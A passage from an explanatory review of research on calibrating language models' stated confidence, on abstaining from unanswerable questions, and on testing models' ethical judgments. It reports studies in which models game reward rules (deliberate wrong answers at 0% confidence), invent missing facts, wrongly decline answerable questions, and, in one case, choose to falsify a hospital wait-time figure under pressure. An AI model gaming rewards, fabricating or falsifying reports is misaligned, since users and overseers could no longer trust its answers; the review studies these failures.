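The last term penalizes any difference between the stated confidence and the true probability, so the model's average reward is highest when it states q = p. With p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40 and stating 50% gives 0.45.

The penalty must square the difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a. If it were the distance between them, its average would be p + q·(1 − 2p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. Whenever p is above one half, this average is smallest at q = 1, so a model that was 70% sure would do best to claim certainty.

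The reward for right answers is essential too. Under the Brier term alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With honest confidence, the full reward averages p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that some other honest scoring rules also work if their penalties are bounded. The logarithmic penalty can fail because it is unbounded. Under it, an answer with p = 0.5 and honestly stated confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence earns zero.

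### Confidence outside the training subject

These rewards require an answer key, so accurate confidence on questions without one has to transfer from training on questions that have one. Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a pretrained model with RLVR and another with RLCR, then tested both on question sets outside their training. The table shows averages over those sets.

| Training questions | Reward | Right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
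|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The two halves of the table cover slightly different sets. Rewarding honest confidence in mathematics roughly halved the ECE on other subjects, with only a small loss of accuracy compared with RLVR. But the Brier score of 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time, and the AUROC of 0.60 shows only a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The improvement from mathematics training probably came mostly from lower confidence overall. More carried over from HotpotQA, where researchers removed some of the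 necessary paragraphs from many questions. That may have given the model practice at noticing missing information, which also helps when it can't recall a fact.

RLCR worked much better on the training subjects. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after RLVR. In mathematics, it was 0.10 after RLCR and 0.26 after RLVR.

RLCR also has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Asking the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on other subjects only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model reached 0.26 without the analysis and 0.21 with it. The analysis therefore helps a little, but training the model with a reward for accurate confidence helps more.

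Even after RLCR, the model sometimes gave different answers when asked the same question several times, with confidences that added up to more than 100% even though only one answer could be right. This happened less often than after RLVR.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for two estimates: its chance of solving the problem, given before it reasons, and the chance that its particular answer is right, given after it answers. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first estimate is 0.25 in all 16 attempts, while the target for the second is 1 in the four successful attempts and 0 in the others. The model earns a Brier-style reward for both estimates, in addition to the usual reward for a right answer.

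On mathematics problems, this method gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that used a single confidence. Outside mathematics, it had the best ECE and Brier score of the methods compared on GPQA's science questions and on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it was competitive but not the best. Matching each confidence to its own target helped most on these unfamiliar question sets.

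The two numbers could also help evaluate self-checking. In the earlier example, a check that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones should raise confidence from 0.70 to 0.91 when an answer passes. If a model's confidence rises this much after a check but its accuracy on such answers doesn't, the check has only made the model sound more confident. Finlay and colleagues treat the difference between the two numbers as a sign of how reasoning changes the model's uncertainty. However, that difference includes the effect of the whole trace, so isolating the effect of a single check would require measuring confidence just before and just after it.

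Rewards like these can only reinforce confidences that the model already states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that GRPO learns only from the values in the sampled responses. If all 16 responses to a question state 95%, comparing them can favour the right answers, but it can't show that 40% would have been a better confidence. Consistent with this limit, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidences on programming tasks clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after RLCR. The paper's alternative, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence, so training can adjust the confidence directly even if the model never samples a better number.

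## Declining to answer when no answer is warranted

A model can state its confidence accurately and still answer every question. Abstention, or declining to give a definite answer, shows whether the model's doubt changes what it does. Suppose a user writes that her dog has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A useful check would detect that the weight is missing and lead the model to request it. A model that detects the gap but assumes the dog weighs 20 kilograms and recommends 100 milligrams has still given a dangerous answer.

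### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

The dog example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a set of tests from Meta. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

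The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It resembles the detection rate d, except that a doubt counts only if the model expresses it in the final answer. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise counts as abstaining. The table shows two reasoning models, each listed below the ordinary model it was built from, and OpenAI's o1, which has no such counterpart in the study.

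| Model | Answerable questions right | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Both reasoning models answered more questions correctly than their counterparts but abstained much less often. Their abstention rates fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. Abstention also fell on the mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest. Model size made little difference. Ordinary Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had recalls of 66%, 64% and 68%.

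Longer thinking mostly did not improve abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's thinking limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. On three question sets, o1's recall was 1 to 3 points lower at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but on one of them, recall was far higher at medium effort than at either.

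The size of the drop is uncertain. Only two matched pairs support it, and the models could reason for at most 4,000 tokens before the researchers forced a final answer. For s1.1, they forced it by adding the words "Final Answer:", which may encourage a definite reply.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, but that comparison included only responses from ordinary models. If its error rate was the same for ordinary and reasoning models, the errors would have made the gap look smaller. They could have exaggerated the gap only if the classifier was more likely to miss abstentions by reasoning models.

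### The effect of RLVR alone

Both reasoning models in the matched pairs learned by imitating reasoning traces, so their results don't show the effect of RLVR. To test that effect, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a family of ordinary assistants whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and finally RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The last two copies differ only in the RLVR stage.

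| Training so far | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44% | 49% |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| + preference tuning | 53% | 67% |
| + RLVR | 51% | 66% |

RLVR lowered recall by only one or two points, far less than the drops in the matched pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut right answers interferes with handling uncertain questions. The direction of the change fits that explanation, but the effect is small. Tülu also wrote no long reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't show how heavier RLVR would affect a model that writes them.

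Preference tuning raised recall by about ten points at both model sizes, so training can also make a model more willing to abstain. But some of Tülu's training examples came from the same source as part of the test, which may have inflated its scores.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

One of s1.1's traces shows how a model can detect a problem without acting on it. The question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. It has four speeds to choose from but gives neither the length of the ladder nor the speed of its base. The model wrote that the length was missing and reread the question. It then tried lengths of 5 metres, 3√2 metres and 6 metres, and wrote that it was going in circles. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second, with no mention of the missing information.

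When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the whole trace along with the answer, it found more expressions of doubt on unanswerable questions, but also more on answerable ones, especially from s1.1, whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait". Reading the trace raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so a doubt in the trace is weaker evidence of a real problem than the ladder example suggests.

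Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise unanswerable questions in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five reasoning models a test set of 284 mathematics problems with missing, ambiguous or unrealistic information, and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The models abstained on between 17% and 54% of the problems.

The models failed in two ways. Sometimes a model invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. More often, in the three models for which the paper gives a breakdown, it kept reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. On one such problem, which used an undefined operation, ⊗, the model kept returning to the missing definition. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the problems, invented an answer on 28% and never finished on 55%. Some of the unfinished traces might have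 ended in an abstention with a higher limit, but the model had often noticed what was wrong with the problem long before it ran out of tokens.

The researchers then interrupted the failed traces at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had never finished, it correctly abstained at least once. It could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, although the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable. By the end of the trace, most probes trained on the models' activations could also distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

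When interrupted, the models were less likely to say "I don't know" in traces that ended in failure than in traces that ended in abstention, and they were less confident when they did say it. The failures therefore seem to involve both weaker doubt and a strong tendency to carry on. The paper's title, which suggests that the models knew no answer was warranted and answered anyway, is only partly right.

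Once a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, Liu and colleagues inserted an instruction not to make assumptions and prompted the model to finish. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61% and Qwen3-8B's from 47% to 75%. Across the five models, accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction worked less well. Qwen3-8B got stuck less often, but it gave made-up answers to 30% of the problems, up from 17%.

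### Newer models and training to abstain

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions from AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one number removed (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, September 2026). The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as the model detected that something was missing.

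All seven models did worse at abstaining than at answering. Ordinary instruction-tuned versions of six of them did better at abstaining than at answering overall, mainly because of four of the six pairs. This supports the 2025 finding with more models, but the main statistical test compares the gap between abstaining and answering, which reasoning training could widen by improving answers as well as by reducing abstention.

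Within the first quarter of the trace, the reasoning models usually detected that something was missing from the question, but they kept writing. In a small comparison study, people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small reasoning models on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. One version of the training rewarded only accuracy, counting a correct abstention as a right answer. Another added a penalty for length. Their own method, SURE, penalises what the model writes after it first mentions missing information:

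reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here accuracy is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40 scores 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12 instead, it scores about 0.92. When the trace never mentions missing information, the penalty is zero.

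The table gives results on held-out AbstentionBench questions, averaged over the models with about 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Abstention recall: subjective or false premise | Abstention recall: other | Right answers: subjective or false premise | Right answers: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Accuracy and length | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
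| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

Rewarding shorter reasoning restored some abstention, but so did rewarding accuracy alone. With the accuracy reward, reasoning traces on unanswerable questions hardly became shorter, falling from an average of 1,261 tokens to 1,170 across the four models. Abstention probably increased because the training included unanswerable questions and gave credit for abstaining on them.

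SURE preserved right answers, while the other rewards made models abstain more but answer less accurately. However, its formula can penalize self-checking that resolves a reasonable doubt. If a model solving an answerable problem writes in sentence 5 of 25 that the price is missing, then finds the price in the question and answers correctly, it receives a reward of only 0.6.

The researchers also tried Liu and colleagues' probe method on one of their models, Qwen3-4B. The model declined 79% of unanswerable questions with or without the probe, possibly because the prompt already encouraged it to stop. With the probe, it also wrongly declined 33% of answerable questions, compared with 18% for the SURE-trained version. A probe that works well on one set of mathematics problems can therefore lead a model to wrongly decline many more answerable questions in a broader mixture.

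All of these tests used new questions of the same kinds as the training questions. They show that small reasoning models can learn to abstain, but not that a model trained to abstain on mathematics would also abstain when giving advice.

### Subjective questions and moral dilemmas

AbstentionBench includes questions of opinion, such as who is the most innovative living inventor, and moral dilemmas from a dataset called MoralChoice. The model should give the generally accepted answer when a dilemma has one and abstain when the right choice is ambiguous.

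Subjective questions were among the harder ones for ordinary models. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 73% of them, 79% of questions with no known answer, and 53% of questions with false premises. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests, the small reasoning models began with a recall of 46% on subjective and false-premise questions combined. That figure doesn't separate the two types, so it can't show how the models handled moral dilemmas.

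Abstaining also means something different on these questions, because a balanced statement of several perspectives counts as abstention. A model could abstain on the question about the friend's expense claims by giving reasons for and against reporting him, which might be less useful than a recommendation that explains what it depends on. Recall on these questions shows whether a model treats a dilemma as open, but not whether it has considered the right things.

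### How often leading models guess

The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. For current models, the best evidence comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

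If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200, its rate is 50%, because it gave a wrong answer to half of the 400 questions it didn't get right.

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. The firm put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that month and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

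A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. In an earlier round of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 1%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The firm therefore also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 48, because it guessed less, although it knew fewer of the answers. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

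The wide spread suggests that the rate depends more on how developers train their models than on reasoning itself, since all four models reason before answering. Large changes between versions support this. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. These comparisons show that a reasoning model can guess much less than its predecessor, though they don't identify what the developers changed.

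### Why better confidence can go with less abstention

Reasoning models abstained less often than their non-reasoning counterparts in these studies, yet Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models usually state their confidence more accurately. Both findings can be true because ranking answers by how doubtful they are is a different task from deciding when to decline.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence in each of its 70 right answers and 60% in each of its 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it still gives all 30 wrong answers if it declines only when its confidence is below 50%. It would decline exactly those 30 if the threshold were 75%. A 50% threshold would almost never have stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from answering, because it seldom stated a confidence below 55%. Ordinary RLVR does not reward a model for using any threshold.

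The studies also measured different kinds of uncertainty. Yoon and colleagues used questions that had right answers, and a model could be uncertain which answer was right. The ladder problem has no right answer without more information. A model that compares the plausibility of the four speeds may become fairly confident in one of them without checking whether the problem can be solved.

Whether a model's doubt affects its answer may also depend on whether it has a clear option to decline. In Kumaran's tests, which offered that option, stated confidence predicted well whether the model would decline. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models with a system prompt telling them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. But Liu and colleagues' five models often failed to abstain despite explicit instructions.

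## Ethical judgments: what a check can be and what models do

Suppose a model advises a user to report a friend who pads his expense claims, and states 80% confidence in that advice. Researchers can't test that number as they would for a factual question, because people disagree about which answers are right, so calibration has no direct meaning here.

Researchers can use people's opinions as an answer key, but a model's stated confidence is then a prediction of what people think. If 80% of a panel would report the friend, a model that states 80% has predicted the panel correctly, even if the panel is wrong. Researchers can also limit the test to moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Good calibration on those questions wouldn't show that a model is right to be 80% sure about a hard one.

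### Tests that need no agreed answer

Researchers can test ethical judgments without knowing the right verdicts. They can check whether a model gives the same verdict on cases that are alike in every relevant way, and whether the verdict stays the same when a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a friend's nationality, is changed. They can also compare the model's reasoning with a list of considerations that a good answer should cover, and check whether its choice fits the reasons it gives.

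A failed consistency test shows that a model has made a mistake, but not which answer is wrong. Suppose it advises one user to report a friend and advises another to keep quiet, though their stories differ only in wording. If the question has one right answer, at least one of the two users got bad advice, whatever that answer is. So if a model gives conflicting verdicts on 10% of such pairs, at least 5% of its answers to them are wrong. The test sets no upper limit on mistakes, because a model that told everyone to report their friends would pass.

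The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of this kind of checking, which he called reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her judgments about particular cases, leaving out any she made in fear, with something to gain, or with little confidence. She then looks for principles that would explain the rest. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until her principles and judgments all fit together.

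A model could check its advice about the friend in the same way. Suppose it advises the user not to report him, but would advise reporting a stranger who had done the same thing. It then has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change one of the verdicts. If it cites loyalty, it can check whether loyalty would also excuse a friend who stole from a charity. This brings in new cases that can conflict with the advice, which rereading the original reasons does not do.

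However, a coherent view can still be wrong, because someone who starts from prejudiced judgments may find principles that fit them. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that fitting beliefs together doesn't justify them unless some were credible to begin with. Rawls's later, wider version of the method also has the person consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them, which makes a prejudice harder to maintain but doesn't guarantee a correct result. Brandt's objection is especially serious for a language model, because its principles and its judgments about cases come from the same training, so neither is an independent check on the other.

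### Covering the relevant considerations

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models cover what matters in a moral dilemma. It contains 1,000 scenarios, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning. In some scenarios the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others the model must decide what to do itself, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

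Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something a response should never contain, to +3, for something critically important. A response earns full marks if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one. A language model assigned the marks. The main results cover the reasoning traces of 14 models on 500 of the scenarios, although for some commercial models only a summary of the trace was available.

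The criteria are about reasoning, so a response can score well whichever verdict it reaches. To confirm this, the researchers had two groups of experts write strong analyses of 30 scenarios, arguing for opposite conclusions. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference well within chance. Because even these analyses left many criteria unmet, a score far below 1 doesn't prove poor reasoning.

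The table shows the percentage of criteria that the models' traces satisfied.

| Type of criterion | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Integrating competing considerations | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

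Chiu and colleagues stress that the models are weak at integrating considerations, that is, at explaining how they interact and which should give way. They give the average as 41.5% in the text, but the 14 results in their table average 47.9%. With the higher average, integration is still the weakest area, but only by about two points.

Chiu and colleagues also compared the models' overall scores with their results on four other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, general reasoning and users' preferences. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. The researchers conclude that results in those areas can't predict moral reasoning, and suggest that logical skill may not transfer easily from science and mathematics to ethics.

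The correlations are weak evidence for that suggestion. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be distinguishable from zero, and an observed value of 0.216 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. Models from the same family also tend to score alike, so the sample contains less information than 14 unrelated models would. On integration, the three Gemini models scored between 26.9% and 33.2%, while the two Qwen models scored 64.7% and 65.1%. Some of the differences between families may come from how much of the trace each company reveals.

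More importantly, these correlations compare different models, so they don't measure transfer, which is a change within a model. If training on mathematics had raised every model's score on moral reasoning by ten points, the correlation across models could still be zero. All 14 were already reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't show how any of them would have scored without that training.

### When models write the criteria

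Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench underestimates the models. The experts had to list everything that mattered in a scenario, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis may leave out some relevant points. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task on 100 scenarios and measured how much of the experts' content appeared in the models' criteria. The table shows the results for the three frontier models and two of the four small ones, alongside the score of each model's ordinary analysis.

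| Model | Experts' content captured (%) | Score for ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |

The models listed most of the considerations that experts find relevant. But the small models did almost as well as the large ones, and Mistral 7B v0.1, released in 2023 before reasoning models trained by RLVR, listed more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a model doesn't need training on mathematics and code to list moral considerations.

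The models' criteria also included points that the experts missed. On 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that only the models wrote and 2,542 that only the experts wrote. Nearly two-thirds of the surplus concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as giving the user concrete steps. The experts more often named consequences specific to the case, such as effects on careers or institutions.

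Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the experts' criteria. Some combined several demands or depended on one line of argument, although the experts had instructions to avoid this. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording where it judged a criterion too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewording changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

The rewriting may have removed real difficulties along with bad wording. Some of the original criteria required a response to name a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning, which MoReBench found to be models' weakest skill. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, met 88% of the rewritten positive criteria, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4. The reply is therefore stronger evidence that models recognise relevant considerations than that they weigh them well.

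Listing considerations on request also differs from checking one's own answer unprompted. If a user asks what matters in the case of the friend's expenses, a model may well mention that his manager might have approved the claims. To check its own advice this way, the model would have to think of the considerations after drafting, notice that the draft ignores the manager, and revise the draft. The difference between the two columns of scores suggests that such a check would often find a consideration the draft left out. But a model can fail to use what it knows, as o4-mini did when it submitted the lily-pad riddle. Zhu and Lazar did not test whether models compare their answers with such a list unprompted.

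### Whether the reasons fit the choice

A model can mention all the right considerations and then make a choice that ignores them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 13 models, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People in the first two stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those in the middle two from social expectations and rules, and those in the last two from abstract principles such as universal rights. The models answered six classic dilemmas, including the case of Heinz, who can save his wife only by stealing a drug. Other language models then assigned a stage to each response.

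The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% of people's. Stage 4, which is typical of about half of people, accounted for 10%. The results hardly changed with the dilemma or the prompt. Kasat and colleagues interpret this as "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning.

That interpretation rests on the doubtful assumption that sound reasoning would match the human distribution of stages. Making fewer mistakes than most adults isn't evidence that a model can't do algebra. If the highest stages are better reasoning, a model that always used them would be reasoning well, and if they aren't, the stages can't measure quality. A model may also appeal to principles in every dilemma for the same reason that a mathematician uses proofs in every problem. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that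 the highest stages resemble the kind of answer that alignment training rewards, so their argument may be partly circular.

Their comparison of reasons with choices is more relevant to self-checking. Across all models, the two were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, repeatedly gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages. This mismatch was smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

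This could mean that training on verifiable tasks helps a model draw conclusions that follow from its reasons. However, these two models were also among the largest, and they differ from the others in much of their training. The measure also has a problem, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their verdicts. Someone can argue from principle for or against stealing the drug, so a choice that looks low-stage may be consistent with the reasons given for it.

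*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models internally distinguish moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, much as people do. These distinctions form during pretraining, and strengthening the activations for a given concern shifts the models' moral answers in predictable ways. So moral concepts affect what these models answer, although this doesn't show that the models check their answers.

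*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's choices with its own judgments instead of using Kohlberg's stages. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus if its average emergency wait is below 30 minutes. The bonus also pays for her job, but the true average is 38 minutes. When asked what Dana should do, the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favoured entering the true figure. When it had to act as Dana and reply with a single letter, it chose to enter 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

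In about 19% of the scenarios where pressure seemed to affect its choices, OLMo-3 usually took an action it had judged wrong. It also did so in 10% of matching scenarios without the pressure, probably because it reasoned before judging but not before acting. A measure based on the probability of each option showed more clearly that pressure widened the gap between the model's judgments and its actions.

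### Sensitivity to irrelevant details

A model's verdict can also depend on how the user phrases the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested, unlike people, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report the friend and when asked whether to keep quiet. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did.

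Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional stories before moral dilemmas. The stories, such as a pleasant one about a picnic or an unpleasant one about a foul smell, had no bearing on the dilemmas. Unpleasant stories generally made the four models tested less likely to choose the action that followed common moral rules, even in dilemmas with a clearly preferred answer.

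The abstract reports shifts of more than 30%, but this figure comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and compares an unpleasant story with no story. Every kind of story, even a pleasant one, made that model choose worse. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one had an effect of at most a little over 10 percentage points. Much of the shift may therefore come from the extra text rather than its mood. On everyday judgments about other people, the effects on GPT-4.1, the largest model, were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

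The main experiment with dilemmas limited the models to three tokens of output, so they answered without reasoning. Allowing them to reason reduced the effect in the clear-cut dilemmas but did not remove it. In one trace, Qwen3-4B wrote that the user might be in a bad mood after an experience with an untidy roommate, and its argument treated this distraction as relevant to what the user was likely to do.

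Explicitly telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help either, and in two models the effect grew. Shaw and colleagues also point out that deciding what is relevant requires moral judgment. Exhaustion might excuse someone from a small duty but not from a large one, so a model can't simply discard everything that isn't part of the dilemma.

### The same model with thinking on and off

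Comparing different models leaves many possible explanations for any difference between them. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, instead gave 100 scenarios to five models with their thinking mode turned off and then on. Each model answered three times in each mode, with a yes-or-no verdict and the ethical framework it claimed to be using, such as utilitarianism. (Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little thinking.)

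Ten of the cases came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or age. The last column shows how many of these ten cases received conflicting verdicts.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Conflicts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 1 → 1 |
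| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 2 → 1 |

Thinking rarely changed the verdict, and more often changed the framework the model used to justify it. A user who reads a different justification may think the model has reconsidered the case, even though the advice is the same.

The fall in conflicting verdicts is a better sign. If the details really were irrelevant, DeepSeek-V3.1 must have given at least 3 wrong verdicts in the 30 versions with thinking off, and at least 1 with thinking on. But the improvement was only four cases across all five models. Thinking didn't make the models more consistent when Madur reworded a scenario without changing its content. Two models did slightly worse, with conflicting verdicts on one pair out of ten, up from none.

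With thinking on, the models also agreed more often on the 21 scenarios that had divided them with thinking off. On average, 6.7 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, up from 5.4. Some of this rise is probably due to chance, because Madur selected these scenarios for that initial disagreement. On four of the other 79 scenarios, where all five models had agreed, thinking led one of them to disagree. Greater agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts improved, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

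Thinking may matter more when a model has to act under pressure. Reblitz-Richardson found that when OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their own judgments. Reasoning of similar length about something other than morality had less effect. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that reasoning made models more honest.

Reblitz-Richardson then tried scenarios in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule. The models had become more consistent with a stated standard that was a bad guide in those cases. Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium also applies here, because making a choice fit a principle helps only if the principle is sound.

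### What RLVR changes

Madur's experiment turns thinking on or off without changing the model's weights, so it tests the use of reasoning, not the training behind it. None of these studies compares how the same model reasons about ethical questions before and after RLVR on mathematics and code, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of RLVR.

Reblitz-Richardson comes closest, testing OLMo-3 after each stage of its training. He measures how much pressure widens the gap between acting and judging, using the probability the model gives to the wrong action. Over 586 scenarios, the figure was 0.015 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.018 after the final stage, RLVR. RLVR itself added about 0.004, an increase that was no longer distinguishable from zero once adjusted for RLVR's general tendency to make a model's choices more decisive.

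The Tülu 3 family of assistants, which AbstentionBench also tested, shows a similar pattern. Its gap was −0.003 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.003 after preference tuning and 0.001 after RLVR, all too small to distinguish from zero. Meta's version of Llama 3.1, which starts from the same pretrained model as Tülu 3, had a gap of 0.028. So the overall training recipe made a clear difference, but RLVR had little effect in either of the two families tested before and after it.

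In all these tests, the models replied with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results suggest that RLVR hardly changes a model's immediate moral choices. They don't show whether RLVR makes a model better at detecting, during a long reasoning trace, that its advice conflicts with something it has already accepted.

### Training on moral questions directly

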